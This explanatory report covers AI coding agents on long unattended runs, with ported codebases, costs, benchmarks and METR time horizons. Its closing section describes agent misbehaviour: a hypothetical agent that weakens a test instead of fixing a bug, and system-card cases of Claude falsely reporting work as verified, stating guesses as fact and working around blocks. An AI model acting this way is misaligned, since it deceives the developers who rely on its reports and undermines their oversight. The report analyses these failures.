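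Outside companies also tried the Rust version, including Prisma, which runs a hosting service that pauses idle programs. The Zig version of Bun treated database connections that had died during a pause as still open, so new requests waited forever. Prisma also saw a memory leak. Both problems were gone in the Rust version, though other changes to Bun in the same period may have helped.

Everyone else had to wait for the stable release, which Sumner announced for 7 July. It came out on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. Shortly before that, Piirainen, a Bun user who had supported the project since its first release in 2022, complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about the missed dates and how much of the project now ran on AI. In one month, Bun's bot had made 15,800 commits (saved changes) and Sumner 790. More than 5,000 proposed changes were still open. Piirainen thought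 the whole rewrite felt like an advertisement for Anthropic.

The port took 11 days to pass its tests, and even though those tests were thorough, the release took another 98 days. The port alone doesn't explain that wait, because Bun 1.4 also added many features, but the gap is useful for judging other claims about fast migrations.

Since August, the signs have been mostly good. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for 166 issues and another port, of TypeScript's type checker, which passes all of the original's conformance tests. At the end of that month, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) described how Trigger.dev had moved its Bun service to version 1.4.4 and removed Node.js, Bun's main rival, from it. A Japanese developer's upgrade log, *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026), lists four things that broke in moving from 1.3 to 1.4, such as a configuration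 file that Bun now reads more strictly. All four needed only small changes to the user's code. Bun had published a list of incompatible changes with the release, so these weren't necessarily mistakes in the port.

In a comment on the day of the merge, quoted by Willison (2026), Hashimoto concluded more broadly that programming languages used to lock projects in, but Bun had shown that it could switch to almost any language in a week or two. Writing the code did take about that long, but the release took three months. Gergely also lists conditions that few projects fully meet: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing the outcome.

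### Krieger's port without a ready test suite

Mike Krieger's project is closer to what most companies would face, because it had no test suite that could check both versions. Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, wanted to speed up releases of an internal tool. Packaging the Python version took about eight minutes for each platform and 30 minutes in all. Anthropic reports that after the port to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, packaging took two seconds and the program started six times faster.

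Krieger redesigned the program instead of keeping its structure, so his rulebook was a design document, and agents couldn't compare the new files with the old ones line by line. He had reviewing agents look for flaws in the design, then ran the whole migration, studied the result, threw it away and improved the instructions. He discarded the second attempt too and kept the third. This applied Sumner's rule to an entire codebase, which works only when it is practical to discard a complete run and start again.

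The gap between Python and TypeScript was also different from the one in Sumner's port. A Python function can accept any object with the right abilities, and a programmer may have to search the whole codebase to find out which objects it receives. In TypeScript, the programmer normally has to write a description of those objects. Sumner had listed the gaps before the translation, but Krieger let the agents translate first and then looked for what was missing. He could also let them run the compiler constantly, because the TypeScript compiler checks a piece of code in seconds.

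Claude wrote a script that ran the old and new programs through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results. Krieger treated any difference as a bug, and a separate agent worked on each failing scenario until all seven matched. Seven scenarios can't cover much of a program this size, so Claude designed a larger set of tests, then ran them overnight and fixed what broke, four nights in a row. These tests revealed small annoyances that the scenarios had missed.

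Unlike with Bun, the same model wrote both the program and the tests, so it could have misunderstood a feature the same way in both. Comparing the results with the original program reduces that risk, but only for behaviour the tests cover. The work included four nights, so the whole job took longer than the weekend given as the headline figure.

Krieger used the cheaper Claude Sonnet for the 12 subagents that did the main translation. Anthropic's general advice is to divide work this way and reserve the largest model for reviewing and writing rules. The main part of the port used 27 million tokens. Even if all of them were billed as Fable 5 output tokens, they would cost $1,350, less than 1% of the cost of the Bun port. However, the token count probably leaves out the discarded runs, the nights of testing and the cached reads, which would make Krieger's method look cheaper than it was.

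In Every's *How Anthropic Uses Claude Fable 5 With Mike Krieger*, an interview from the day before Fable 5's release, Krieger describes a similar way of working on other projects. He says he plans the architecture with the model, sometimes correcting it when a design would work on only one server, then leaves it to run overnight and reviews the result. Anthropic doesn't report how many bugs users of the Python tool found after the port, and because the code is internal, outsiders can't look for them as they did with Bun.

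## Long unattended runs at other companies: results and cost

Users outside Anthropic have mostly described jobs that were smaller than the Bun port and that Fable 5 did in an afternoon or overnight. Two of these accounts, about Base44 and Cognition, appear on Anthropic's website. The small web studio Pixelhop and two individual developers published theirs independently.

### Two customer stories on Anthropic's website

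Base44's service uses Claude models to build apps from written descriptions. With each request, it sends the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. The prompt has hundreds of variants, such as those for free users and subscribers. A change to one part could affect many others, so Base44 let only its most senior engineers work on it.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes how Fable 5 rebuilt Base44's prompt. The team spent about an hour exchanging questions and answers with the model, then left it to work alone for four hours. It returned 90% to 95% of what they needed, and they released the changes that afternoon. The model also pointed out that Base44's tests didn't cover caching, even though a change to the prompt can break the cache and raise costs across millions of users.

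The story gives no basis for the 90% to 95% figure and no description of what was missing. The missing part can't have taken long to fix if the team released the changes the same day. Base44 also had a good way to check the result because it runs A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare what happens. Without them, people might have needed longer to read hundreds of prompt variants than the model took to write them.

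Cognition makes Devin, an AI software engineer that companies can use for jobs such as migrations. Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, recalls in the company's instalment of Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) that he asked Fable 5 at bedtime to keep working until he woke up. It worked for eight hours and made "real progress". He says earlier models stayed on task for an hour at most. An earlier Opus model once finished a database migration but left subtle bugs. On a migration that had caused earlier models trouble, Fable 5 first wrote down the conditions that had to stay true throughout, then kept to them.

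Alberti doesn't name the overnight task or say how much of it was finished, what engineers had to correct, or what it cost. Eight hours of work is not impressive in itself. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Nate Schmidt, an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor, once let an Opus model try for 12 to 16 hours to land a simulated rocket on the moon, and it never did. The progress Alberti describes therefore matters more than the length of the run, and readers have only his word for it.

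The series also covers the Japanese internet company Rakuten. None of the four stories explains how Anthropic chose the companies, gives the price of a run, or describes a job that Fable 5 failed to finish. Base44, Cognition and Cursor sell products that use Claude, so they benefit if customers think highly of it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) points out that Anthropic selected the customer testimonials for that launch, and Anthropic presumably selects these longer stories too. The stories are useful examples of what experienced customers have got from Fable 5, but they can't show how often a run goes this well.

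### Pixelhop's four-hour rebuild

Pixelhop's account has more detail and includes a price. A colleague had built a prototype web app by letting an AI model write the code without constraints, which left one file with 22,095 lines. The app was online but had no real users. The studio asked Fable 5, running in Claude Code, to rebuild it on Pixelhop's standard template, move the data to a different kind of database and put the new version online.

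Jozef reports in *Our first real test of Fable 5* that people spent about fifteen minutes on the work during the run, making a handful of decisions and configuring two internet address settings. Most of the preparation was already done, because the template contained the studio's patterns for the model to follow. After four hours, Fable 5 had divided the big file into five packages, rebuilt 17 pages, moved 24 database tables and written 198 tests, all of which passed. It delivered the work in nine parts that people could review separately. People still had to rehearse the final switch, configure two settings in outside services, and make the switch.

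Jozef was especially impressed that two automated code reviewers, which usually find many problems in AI-written code, found almost none. That is better evidence of the code's quality than the 198 tests, because Fable 5 wrote those itself. But Jozef published the account one day after the model's release, too early to know how the code would hold up in use.

Claude Code estimated that the session would have cost about $476 at API prices, of which $446 was for Fable 5 and most of the rest for Opus. The run added 39,371 lines at 1.2 cents per line, compared with 16 cents for Bun's port, which involved far more checking. The total was still high for an afternoon's work. In August, Anthropic put the average cost of Claude Code at large companies at around $13 per developer per working day.

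Pixelhop has a Max subscription, so it didn't pay the $476, but the run used 30% of its weekly allowance. If that 30% corresponds to $476 of usage, a full week's allowance was worth nearly $1,600 at API prices, on a plan that costs $200 a month.

Jozef writes that Pixelhop would "probably not" pay $476 to do it again, even though the run replaced three to four weeks of a senior developer's work. Jozef's real alternative was Opus 4.8, which could have done the job within the subscription if someone had split it into pieces and checked each one. At $150 an hour, the rate implied by OpenAI's figures for Asana, $476 buys just over three hours of an engineer's time. Fable 5 would be worth the money if it saved more supervision time than that, which seems quite possible on a job of this size.

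Anthropic now lets Max and Ultra subscribers spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable models, while those on the cheaper Pro plan have to buy credits. Jozef had expected subscribers to lose Fable unless they paid API prices.

### Two disappointing nights

The Platform Layer's *I tested Fable 5 on a real engineering project* describes a run that began badly. Fable 5 worked for about two hours at xhigh effort, with one short interruption for extra instructions, and none of the app's ten tabs was good enough to show anyone. The project had 32,700 lines of code, 14,000 lines of documentation and 17 design images. Its developer had prepared carefully, with detailed specifications, mostly independent task descriptions and a prompt written with help from a Sonnet model.

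Before going to bed, the developer typed "Make all 10 tabs demoable. Do whatever it takes," and asked for a list of any obstacles. Fable 5 ran for three more hours. It fixed some nasty bugs and made the tabs more coherent, but the interface still fell short of what the developer wanted. The work also exposed gaps in the specifications, which the developer then had to fill. The whole test used about 20% of a weekly allowance plus some paid tokens.

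The developer concludes that too many restrictions had made the model timid. Another explanation is that the first prompt put analysis and task descriptions ahead of building, and Fable 5 spent its first 35 minutes on the analysis. The second prompt made ten working tabs the goal, which the first had not, and Fable 5 could now build on the earlier analysis. This one project therefore can't show whether a loose prompt would have worked from the start.

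The other disappointing run produced a lot of work with obvious faults. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, rjcorwin describes writing a specification for four new stages of a computer game about seafaring cats, giving it to a group of agents and going to sleep. A lead agent supervised two others, one using Fable 5 and one using Opus. Overnight, Fable 5 built a neighbourhood eight times the previous size, the game's first cutscenes, 29 images and 17 sound clips. It also tried 31 times to join its own game until it could play it, while Opus spent about 12 minutes on checking, mostly reading files.

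In the morning, cars drove sideways, characters got stuck inside buildings, and the ship appeared on land. The agent had played the game without noticing these faults, which a person could see at a glance. Once rjcorwin described a fault, Fable 5 could usually fix it and check the fix with a screenshot. Two days of this work used about half of the weekly allowance on the $200 plan, which is too much for a hobby.

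Both projects had to look right, and neither had an automatic check for that. Base44 could measure its new prompt, and Pixelhop could compare its app with the old one and with its template. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the available checks as to the amount of preparation.

### Where the money goes

Most of the cost of a long run comes from rereading the conversation at each step, even at Fable 5's reduced cache rate of $1 per million tokens. New text costs slightly more than the normal input price because Anthropic also has to store it in the cache. The rate is $12.50 per million tokens for five minutes of storage, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026).

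paddo (2026), in *Two Meters*, calculated what ten days of Claude Code use would have cost at API prices. Across 8,002 requests to Fable 5, cached rereading made up 67% of the cost, storing new text about 20%, and the model's output only 12%. The average request cost 42 cents, which means that paddo's conversations averaged about 280,000 tokens. In Bun's port, rereading was a smaller share, about 44%, probably because many of its agents had short conversations.

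Rereading also grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose a run starts with 2,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 more, 500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by a command. The model rereads 2,000 tokens at step 2, 4,000 at step 3, and 798,000 at step 400. If each step adds *t* tokens, the model rereads *t* × *N* × (*N* − 1) / 2 tokens in total over *N* steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the rereading.

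| Steps | Fable 5: output and new text | Fable 5: rereading | Fable 5: total | Fable 5.2: total | Opus 5.5: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5 | $10 | $15 | $6 | $4 |
| 200 | $10 | $40 | $50 | $16 | $12 |
| 400 | $20 | $160 | $180 | $48 | $40 |

At 400 steps, the conversation has 800,000 tokens and nearly fills the context window. Compaction shortens it, so the cost per step drops, then climbs again.

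The longest run costs about a quarter as much on Fable 5.2 as on Fable 5, mainly because rereading is 80% cheaper. Input and output cost half as much on Opus 5.5 as on Fable 5.2, but rereading costs $0.20 per million tokens on both, so the saving from switching to Opus 5.5 shrinks from a third at 100 steps to a sixth at 400, as the table shows.

Pixelhop didn't publish its token counts. If its costs were divided like paddo's and Fable 5.2 needed the same number of tokens, the $446 for Fable 5 would fall to about $180 on Fable 5.2.

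Waiting for slow commands can be expensive too. For developers who pay by the token, the cache lasts five minutes by default, and many test suites take longer. Martin (2026) warns in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that if the cache expires during a long command, the next request has to store the whole conversation again. For 500,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, that costs $5 instead of 10 cents, so twenty slow test runs in one night would add about $100. Developers can choose a one-hour cache, which costs more for new text but would avoid most of this expense. Subscribers get an hour by default.

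### Subagents and high effort

Subagents can raise or lower the cost of a run. A subagent starts with a short conversation, so its steps are cheap, but it may have to read files that the main agent has already read. Many subagents running at once can also use up an allowance before anyone notices. paddo quotes a Fable 5.1 user who used up a five-hour allowance in 16 minutes with five subagents at high effort, and in 8 minutes with eight. A user writing on rentierdigital.xyz used up a quota when one request at xhigh effort turned into 12 parallel ones, and says it was their own fault for not telling Claude what it could delegate.

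Higher effort also costs more. Martin reports that on a set of hard coding tasks, Fable 5 cost $5.35 per task at low effort and $19.00 at max, and scored much higher at max. But Franzen reports that on a newer version of that test, Fable 5.2 averaged $44.70 per task at max and scored lower than at xhigh.

Subscribers can't work out these costs precisely, because Anthropic doesn't publish how it converts tokens into allowance. Anthropic's price cut for rereading with Fable 5.1 applied only to customers who pay by the token. At max effort, Fable 5.1 wrote 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 in one set of tests. Some subscribers therefore used up their allowance sooner with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had presented as cheaper.

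### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to save money is to keep conversations short. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* recommends clearing the conversation between tasks, naming the exact file to work on, and setting commands to print less. Rereading a 5,000-token list of 400 passing tests at each of 300 later steps costs $1.50 on Fable 5 and 30 cents on Fable 5.2.

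Users can also have Fable plan and review while cheaper models write the code. Willison (2026) did this with a standing instruction to Claude Code in July. Claude saved a rule that assigns substantial coding to Sonnet subagents and trivial edits to Haiku subagents. Fable handles design, auditing and other work that needs judgement, and reviews each result before saving it to the project. Willison found that he got a lot done while his Fable allowance shrank more slowly, though he gave no figures.

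Osmani quotes Anthropic's developer account, which has suggested the reverse arrangement. Sonnet 5 does the job and calls Fable 5 as an "advisor" when it needs guidance, so most tokens are billed at Sonnet 5's lower rate. This suits work that is routine apart from a few difficult decisions, but it relies on Sonnet 5 calling Fable 5 when those decisions come up.

Delegating the 400-step run saves money mainly by shortening the conversations. The run costs $48 in one conversation on Fable 5.2 and $24 when divided into four conversations of 100 steps. The total falls to $15 if Fable 5.2 handles one of the four, for planning and review, and Sonnet 5.5 handles the other three at the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Shorter conversations account for $24 of the $33 saved. The cheaper model accounts for only $9 because rereading also costs $0.20 on Sonnet 5.5. The saving would be smaller in practice,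 since each new conversation has to read some files and instructions again.

These sums also use the same number of steps for every model, but a weaker model may need more attempts. In the newer coding test, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at high effort. Opus 5.5 has half the token price, but it needed max effort to get nearly the same score and averaged $12.82 per task.

Companies therefore have to measure the cost of finished work. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Rakuten tracks the cost per task and the share of tasks completed, and uses Fable 5 only where its extra ability changes the outcome. Schmidt at Cursor considers a cheaper model when he already knows roughly how to reach the result, and uses Fable when he doesn't.

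## What benchmarks show about long coding tasks

Most of the runs described so far involved one project and one model, so they can't show how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.8. Benchmarks make comparison easier by giving several models the same tasks and grading them the same way. But most coding benchmarks use tasks much shorter than the Bun port, and their grading tends to leave out things a company would care about, such as whether its programmers can understand the new code.

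### Fable 5's launch scores

In SWE-bench Pro, a model gets a real software project and a description of a bug or missing feature. It edits the code, and the grader then runs tests the model hasn't seen. Some check the requested change, and others check that nothing else broke. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, says the tasks could take a professional hours to days. Fable 5's reported score at launch was 80.3%, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

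Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives the model a command line and a job, such as compiling an old program. A script then checks whether the job is done. Fable 5's reported score was 88.0%. Some jobs would take an expert less than an hour and others a day or more, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well the model does on the long ones.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is stricter about code quality. The model has to solve difficult tasks while meeting what Anthropic calls "the standards of high-quality production codebases". On the hardest set of tasks, Fable 5 reportedly scored 29.3%, Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%. Anthropic says Fable 5 had the highest score of any leading model even at medium effort. Anthropic doesn't say how long the tasks would take a person.

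Even the best model failed about seven in ten of FrontierCode's hardest tasks, while passing four in five on SWE-bench Pro. Harder tasks and stricter grading could both contribute to the difference, but the scores don't show how much each does. Cognition sells a product that uses Claude, although a benchmark with so many failures does little to promote it.

### Cursor's test and the moon landing

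Cursor built its own benchmark, CursorBench, because public benchmark scores no longer matched what developers thought of the models. Its tasks imitate the vague prompts programmers type. One consists of an error report and the word "fix". Another blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model questions the user or goes along with the mistake. Cursor expects a correct answer but mainly wants to know whether the model understood the request.

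Fable 5 scored 72.9% at max effort, a new high for the test. The score was so high that Nate Schmidt's team at Cursor suspected cheating. They read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks and found that it had solved problems no earlier model had solved, and in fewer steps. Anthropic published this account and calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because Cursor offers every major model alongside its own. Cursor has less reason than Anthropic to favour Claude, but the account leaves out the other models' scores and how long the tasks would take a person, so readers can't tell how big the lead was or whether any of the tasks were long.

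In Schmidt's simulated moon landing, the Opus model made a long attempt that failed. Its rocket ran out of fuel in orbit, and after the model added much more, the rocket was too heavy to leave the atmosphere. Fable 5 got the same one-line prompt. Its first rocket went into orbit and came back down. Schmidt thought this was the same failure until he read the transcript and saw that the model had planned a test flight to collect data for the next attempt. Fable 5 landed on the moon after a couple of hours.

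Each model had only one run, so luck may have affected the results. Neither CursorBench nor the moon landing tested work lasting days to weeks, which Schmidt said he wanted to try next.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.

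METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For other tasks, it relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs each model six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of how long the task takes humans.

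A simplified version of that curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *t* / *h*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. METR also fits how steeply the curve falls, which this version leaves out. The table applies the formula to two invented models, A with a horizon of four hours and B with one of eight.

| Time a person needs | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds | B's lead |
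|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 97% | 3 points |
| 1 hour | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| 64 hours | 6% | 11% | 5 points |

Model A's 50% horizon is four hours because its curve crosses 50% there. Its 80% horizon is only one hour. Neither number measures how long the model runs. It might finish a four-hour task in twenty minutes, or spend all night on a one-hour task and fail. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Cognition's eight-hour run is therefore not evidence of an eight-hour horizon.

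METR also doesn't count a job made up of many short tasks as a long task. Its example is 1,000 one-hour maths problems, which it treats as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It is interested in work where each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault. A large migration includes both kinds of work. Replacing an old function in 10,000 places is mostly short work that many subagents can do at once, while untangling Bun's circular dependencies was closer to a true long task. So even if Stripe is right in estimating that the migration would have taken a team two months, Fable 5 didn't need a two-month horizon to do it.

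A model with a 50% success rate is also more reliable on some tasks than others. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is hard for a developer to tell beforehand which group a job belongs to, and so whether to rely on the model for it.

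A 50% success rate is far too low for work nobody will check. One of the original METR study's main authors points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the simplified curve, Model B, which has an eight-hour horizon, would reach 98% only on tasks of about ten minutes. Real curves may differ a lot at high success rates, and the same author says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length.

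The human times are also biased, because METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, like a recent hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster, so a task that METR counts as eight hours might take a company's own engineer much less time.

### Estimates for the longest tasks

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list in May 2026, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is so wide because only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Reliably solving three of those five instead of two raises a model's success rate on them from 40% to 60%. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

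METR had already tried to fix this. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January expansion that increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the top of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Within four months, Mythos Preview had also exceeded what the new task set could measure.

Time horizon estimates also depend on which tasks are included and how accurate the human times are. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), excluding the publicly available tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, although METR thought the high scores on those tasks were legitimate. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

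*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, also found that individual horizon estimates are less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human completion times were wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike barely changes the ratios between their horizons.

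Equal ratios don't always represent equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the same 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Equal ratios correspond more closely to equal progress above 30 minutes, the range that matters for long coding runs.

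As of August 2026, METR's list had no estimate for Fable 5. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would make horizons about ten times longer in a year.

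MirrorCode, developed by Epoch AI and METR, has even longer tasks. A model has to rebuild an existing program so that the new version behaves the same way. In April 2026, Epoch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line collection of biology software on its own, a task Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. So a model could already do at least one kind of weeks-long coding task before Fable 5 came out. As with the Bun port, the original program fully specifies what the new one should do.

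### Does Fable 5's lead grow with task length?

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because any better model would show a growing lead over some range of task lengths. In the table of invented models, Model B's lead grows from 3 points on 15-minute tasks to 17 points on four-hour tasks because both models complete nearly all the short ones. The lead then shrinks because both fail most of the longest tasks.

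Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, give a fairer comparison. Model B's odds are twice Model A's in every row. If Fable 5 has a special advantage on long tasks, the ratio of its odds to Opus 4.8's should increase as tasks get longer.

The launch scores fit that idea but don't test it properly. Fable 5's odds of success were 1.8 times those of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.7 times on FrontierCode's hardest set. But FrontierCode's tasks may be harder without being longer, and its graders also look at quality, so the larger gap might be there because Fable 5 writes tidier code. A proper test would group one benchmark's tasks by how long they take a human, then compare the two models on each group with the same harness and effort level. Anthropic's post doesn't describe such a comparison.

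Schmidt's moon landing and Anthropic's Slay the Spire test both suggest that Fable 5 is better at using earlier results to plan later steps, which would help more in long tasks than in short ones. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also recommends its successor, Fable 5.2, for difficult, complex or long tasks, though it finds the model no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Anthropic's statement is therefore plausible, but the published scores are stronger evidence that Fable 5's lead grows with task difficulty than that it grows with task length.

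### Standings in late 2026

Fable 5's scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) covers the fourteen results Anthropic published with Fable 5.2 in November. On FrontierCode 2.0, which checks whether open-source maintainers would accept the model's changes, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at xhigh effort and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at its best. These scores aren't comparable with Fable 5's 29.3%, which came from the hardest part of an earlier version of the benchmark.

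The biggest gain on long work was on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, including design and video as well as programming. A typical project takes a freelancer more than a working day. Human judges found that a client would accept 41.3% of Fable 5.2's results, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 two months earlier.

Anthropic made all these measurements itself. It compared Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra rather than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and half of the fourteen rows have no result for either GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic also had Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each spend thirty hours, with about 1,000 agents, putting a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. This is much closer to a long unattended run than most benchmarks are, but each model made only one attempt.

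In an independent review before release, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. But Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that neither they nor four other models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees when they did tasks from Epoch's own work and were judged by people who needed that work. Epoch is a research organisation, so a software company might see different results.

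### What the scores leave out

Most benchmarks specify exactly what the model should do so that a program can grade the answer. Real requests are often incomplete, and an unattended agent has to fill in the gaps by itself. CursorBench includes vague requests. However, METR's author says METR's original task set had no tasks in which the model exchanges messages with a person, though most projects lasting months involve several people.

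Code that passes the tests may also not be good enough for a project's maintainers. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. That result predates Fable 5, and newer models may write more acceptable code. METR also found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. FrontierCode is useful because its score is meant to include this judgement.

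Coding scores are a particularly poor guide to work that has to look right. METR reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because the models misread what was on the screen. Models have improved since then, but such a gap would help explain why Fable 5 built a large neighbourhood for a game overnight without detecting that the cars drove sideways.

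Long runs raise another problem because the agent keeps building on its own code. Suppose an agent adds discounts to the shop's software, then gift cards, then returns, each time by copying the function that calculates the total and changing a few lines. Every test passes. When the tax rate changes, someone has to correct four functions instead of one, and the shop charges the wrong amount if they miss any. A benchmark that starts each task with a fresh copy of someone else's project can't detect this. A test would have to ask the model to make a series of changes to its own earlier code and check whether the later ones took longer or broke more. SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode both grade separate changes, so a high score on either is weak evidence about the state of a codebase after a week of unattended work.

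*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models can complete inside the company with 80% success. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from general ability scores, and the companies' data concern research rather than ordinary programming. Still, an error would have to be very large to remove a gap of that size.

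METR has also begun to measure how much human time a model saves. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which gives a language model extra training. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The conditions favored Fable 5, because Opus 4.6 was two versions older than Opus 4.8 and the task had a single number to improve, which suits an agent well. Even so, people using Fable 5 needed more than half as much of their own time as the Opus group to reach the same result.

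## Unrequested actions and false reports in unattended runs

During an overnight run, nobody is there to stop a coding agent after a wrong step, so the agent builds its next step on the mistake. A completion condition adds to the risk because an agent can often meet it with a shortcut.

Suppose the shop's software has a test in which a customer buys three items at $3.33 each with a 10% discount. The total should be $8.99, but the program rounds each discounted price before adding them up and gets $9.00. The agent's goal is to make all the tests pass. It changes the test to accept any total within five cents instead of correcting the rounding. The test passes, and the agent then writes code for refunds and invoices that uses the same faulty function. On an order of 300 such items, the shop charges 90 cents too much. A developer who saw the change to the test could have rejected it in a minute,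 but by morning three parts of the program share the mistake. The /goal evaluator would accept the result unless the condition forbade changes to the tests.

### What Anthropic documents for Fable 5

Anthropic says in its prompting guide that Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody asked for. It gives the mild examples of drafting an email and making backup branches (separate lines of work in Git).

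False progress reports can do more damage, because the user may rely on them to decide what to check. For long runs, Anthropic recommends telling the model to check each claim against a tool result from the same session and to say what it hasn't verified. In Anthropic's tests, this "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic doesn't give the rate with or without the instruction, so users can't tell how many false reports remain. The instruction wouldn't help with the weakened test, since the agent could truthfully report that the test passed.

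Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report released with Fable 5, covers tests run mostly on Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic sampled 886 of its staff's everyday uses of a nearly finished version and had Claude search them for clear mistakes and group the results.

| Mistake | Uses out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
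| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one case, an employee asked Claude to monitor a software release. Claude reported "no error signal at all", but it had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 errors of another type piled up. In another, Claude described a rebuilt revenue report as "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the report failed when the user immediately ran it. In a third, Claude wrote up a security flaw based on a test session in which it had done nothing.

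In the last two cases, a user exposed the mistake by running the program or asking for proof. During the review of the failed release, Claude acknowledged that this was the third time the user had caught a real error by expressing doubt. Nobody makes such checks during an unattended run, so the same mistakes would last longer and affect more of the later work.

If the 1.8% rate applied equally to every job, a developer who gave the model 50 jobs would have a 60% chance of receiving at least one false report of finished work. The true rate could be higher, because Claude may have missed some cases when it searched the transcripts.

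### Shortcuts, concealment and destructive actions

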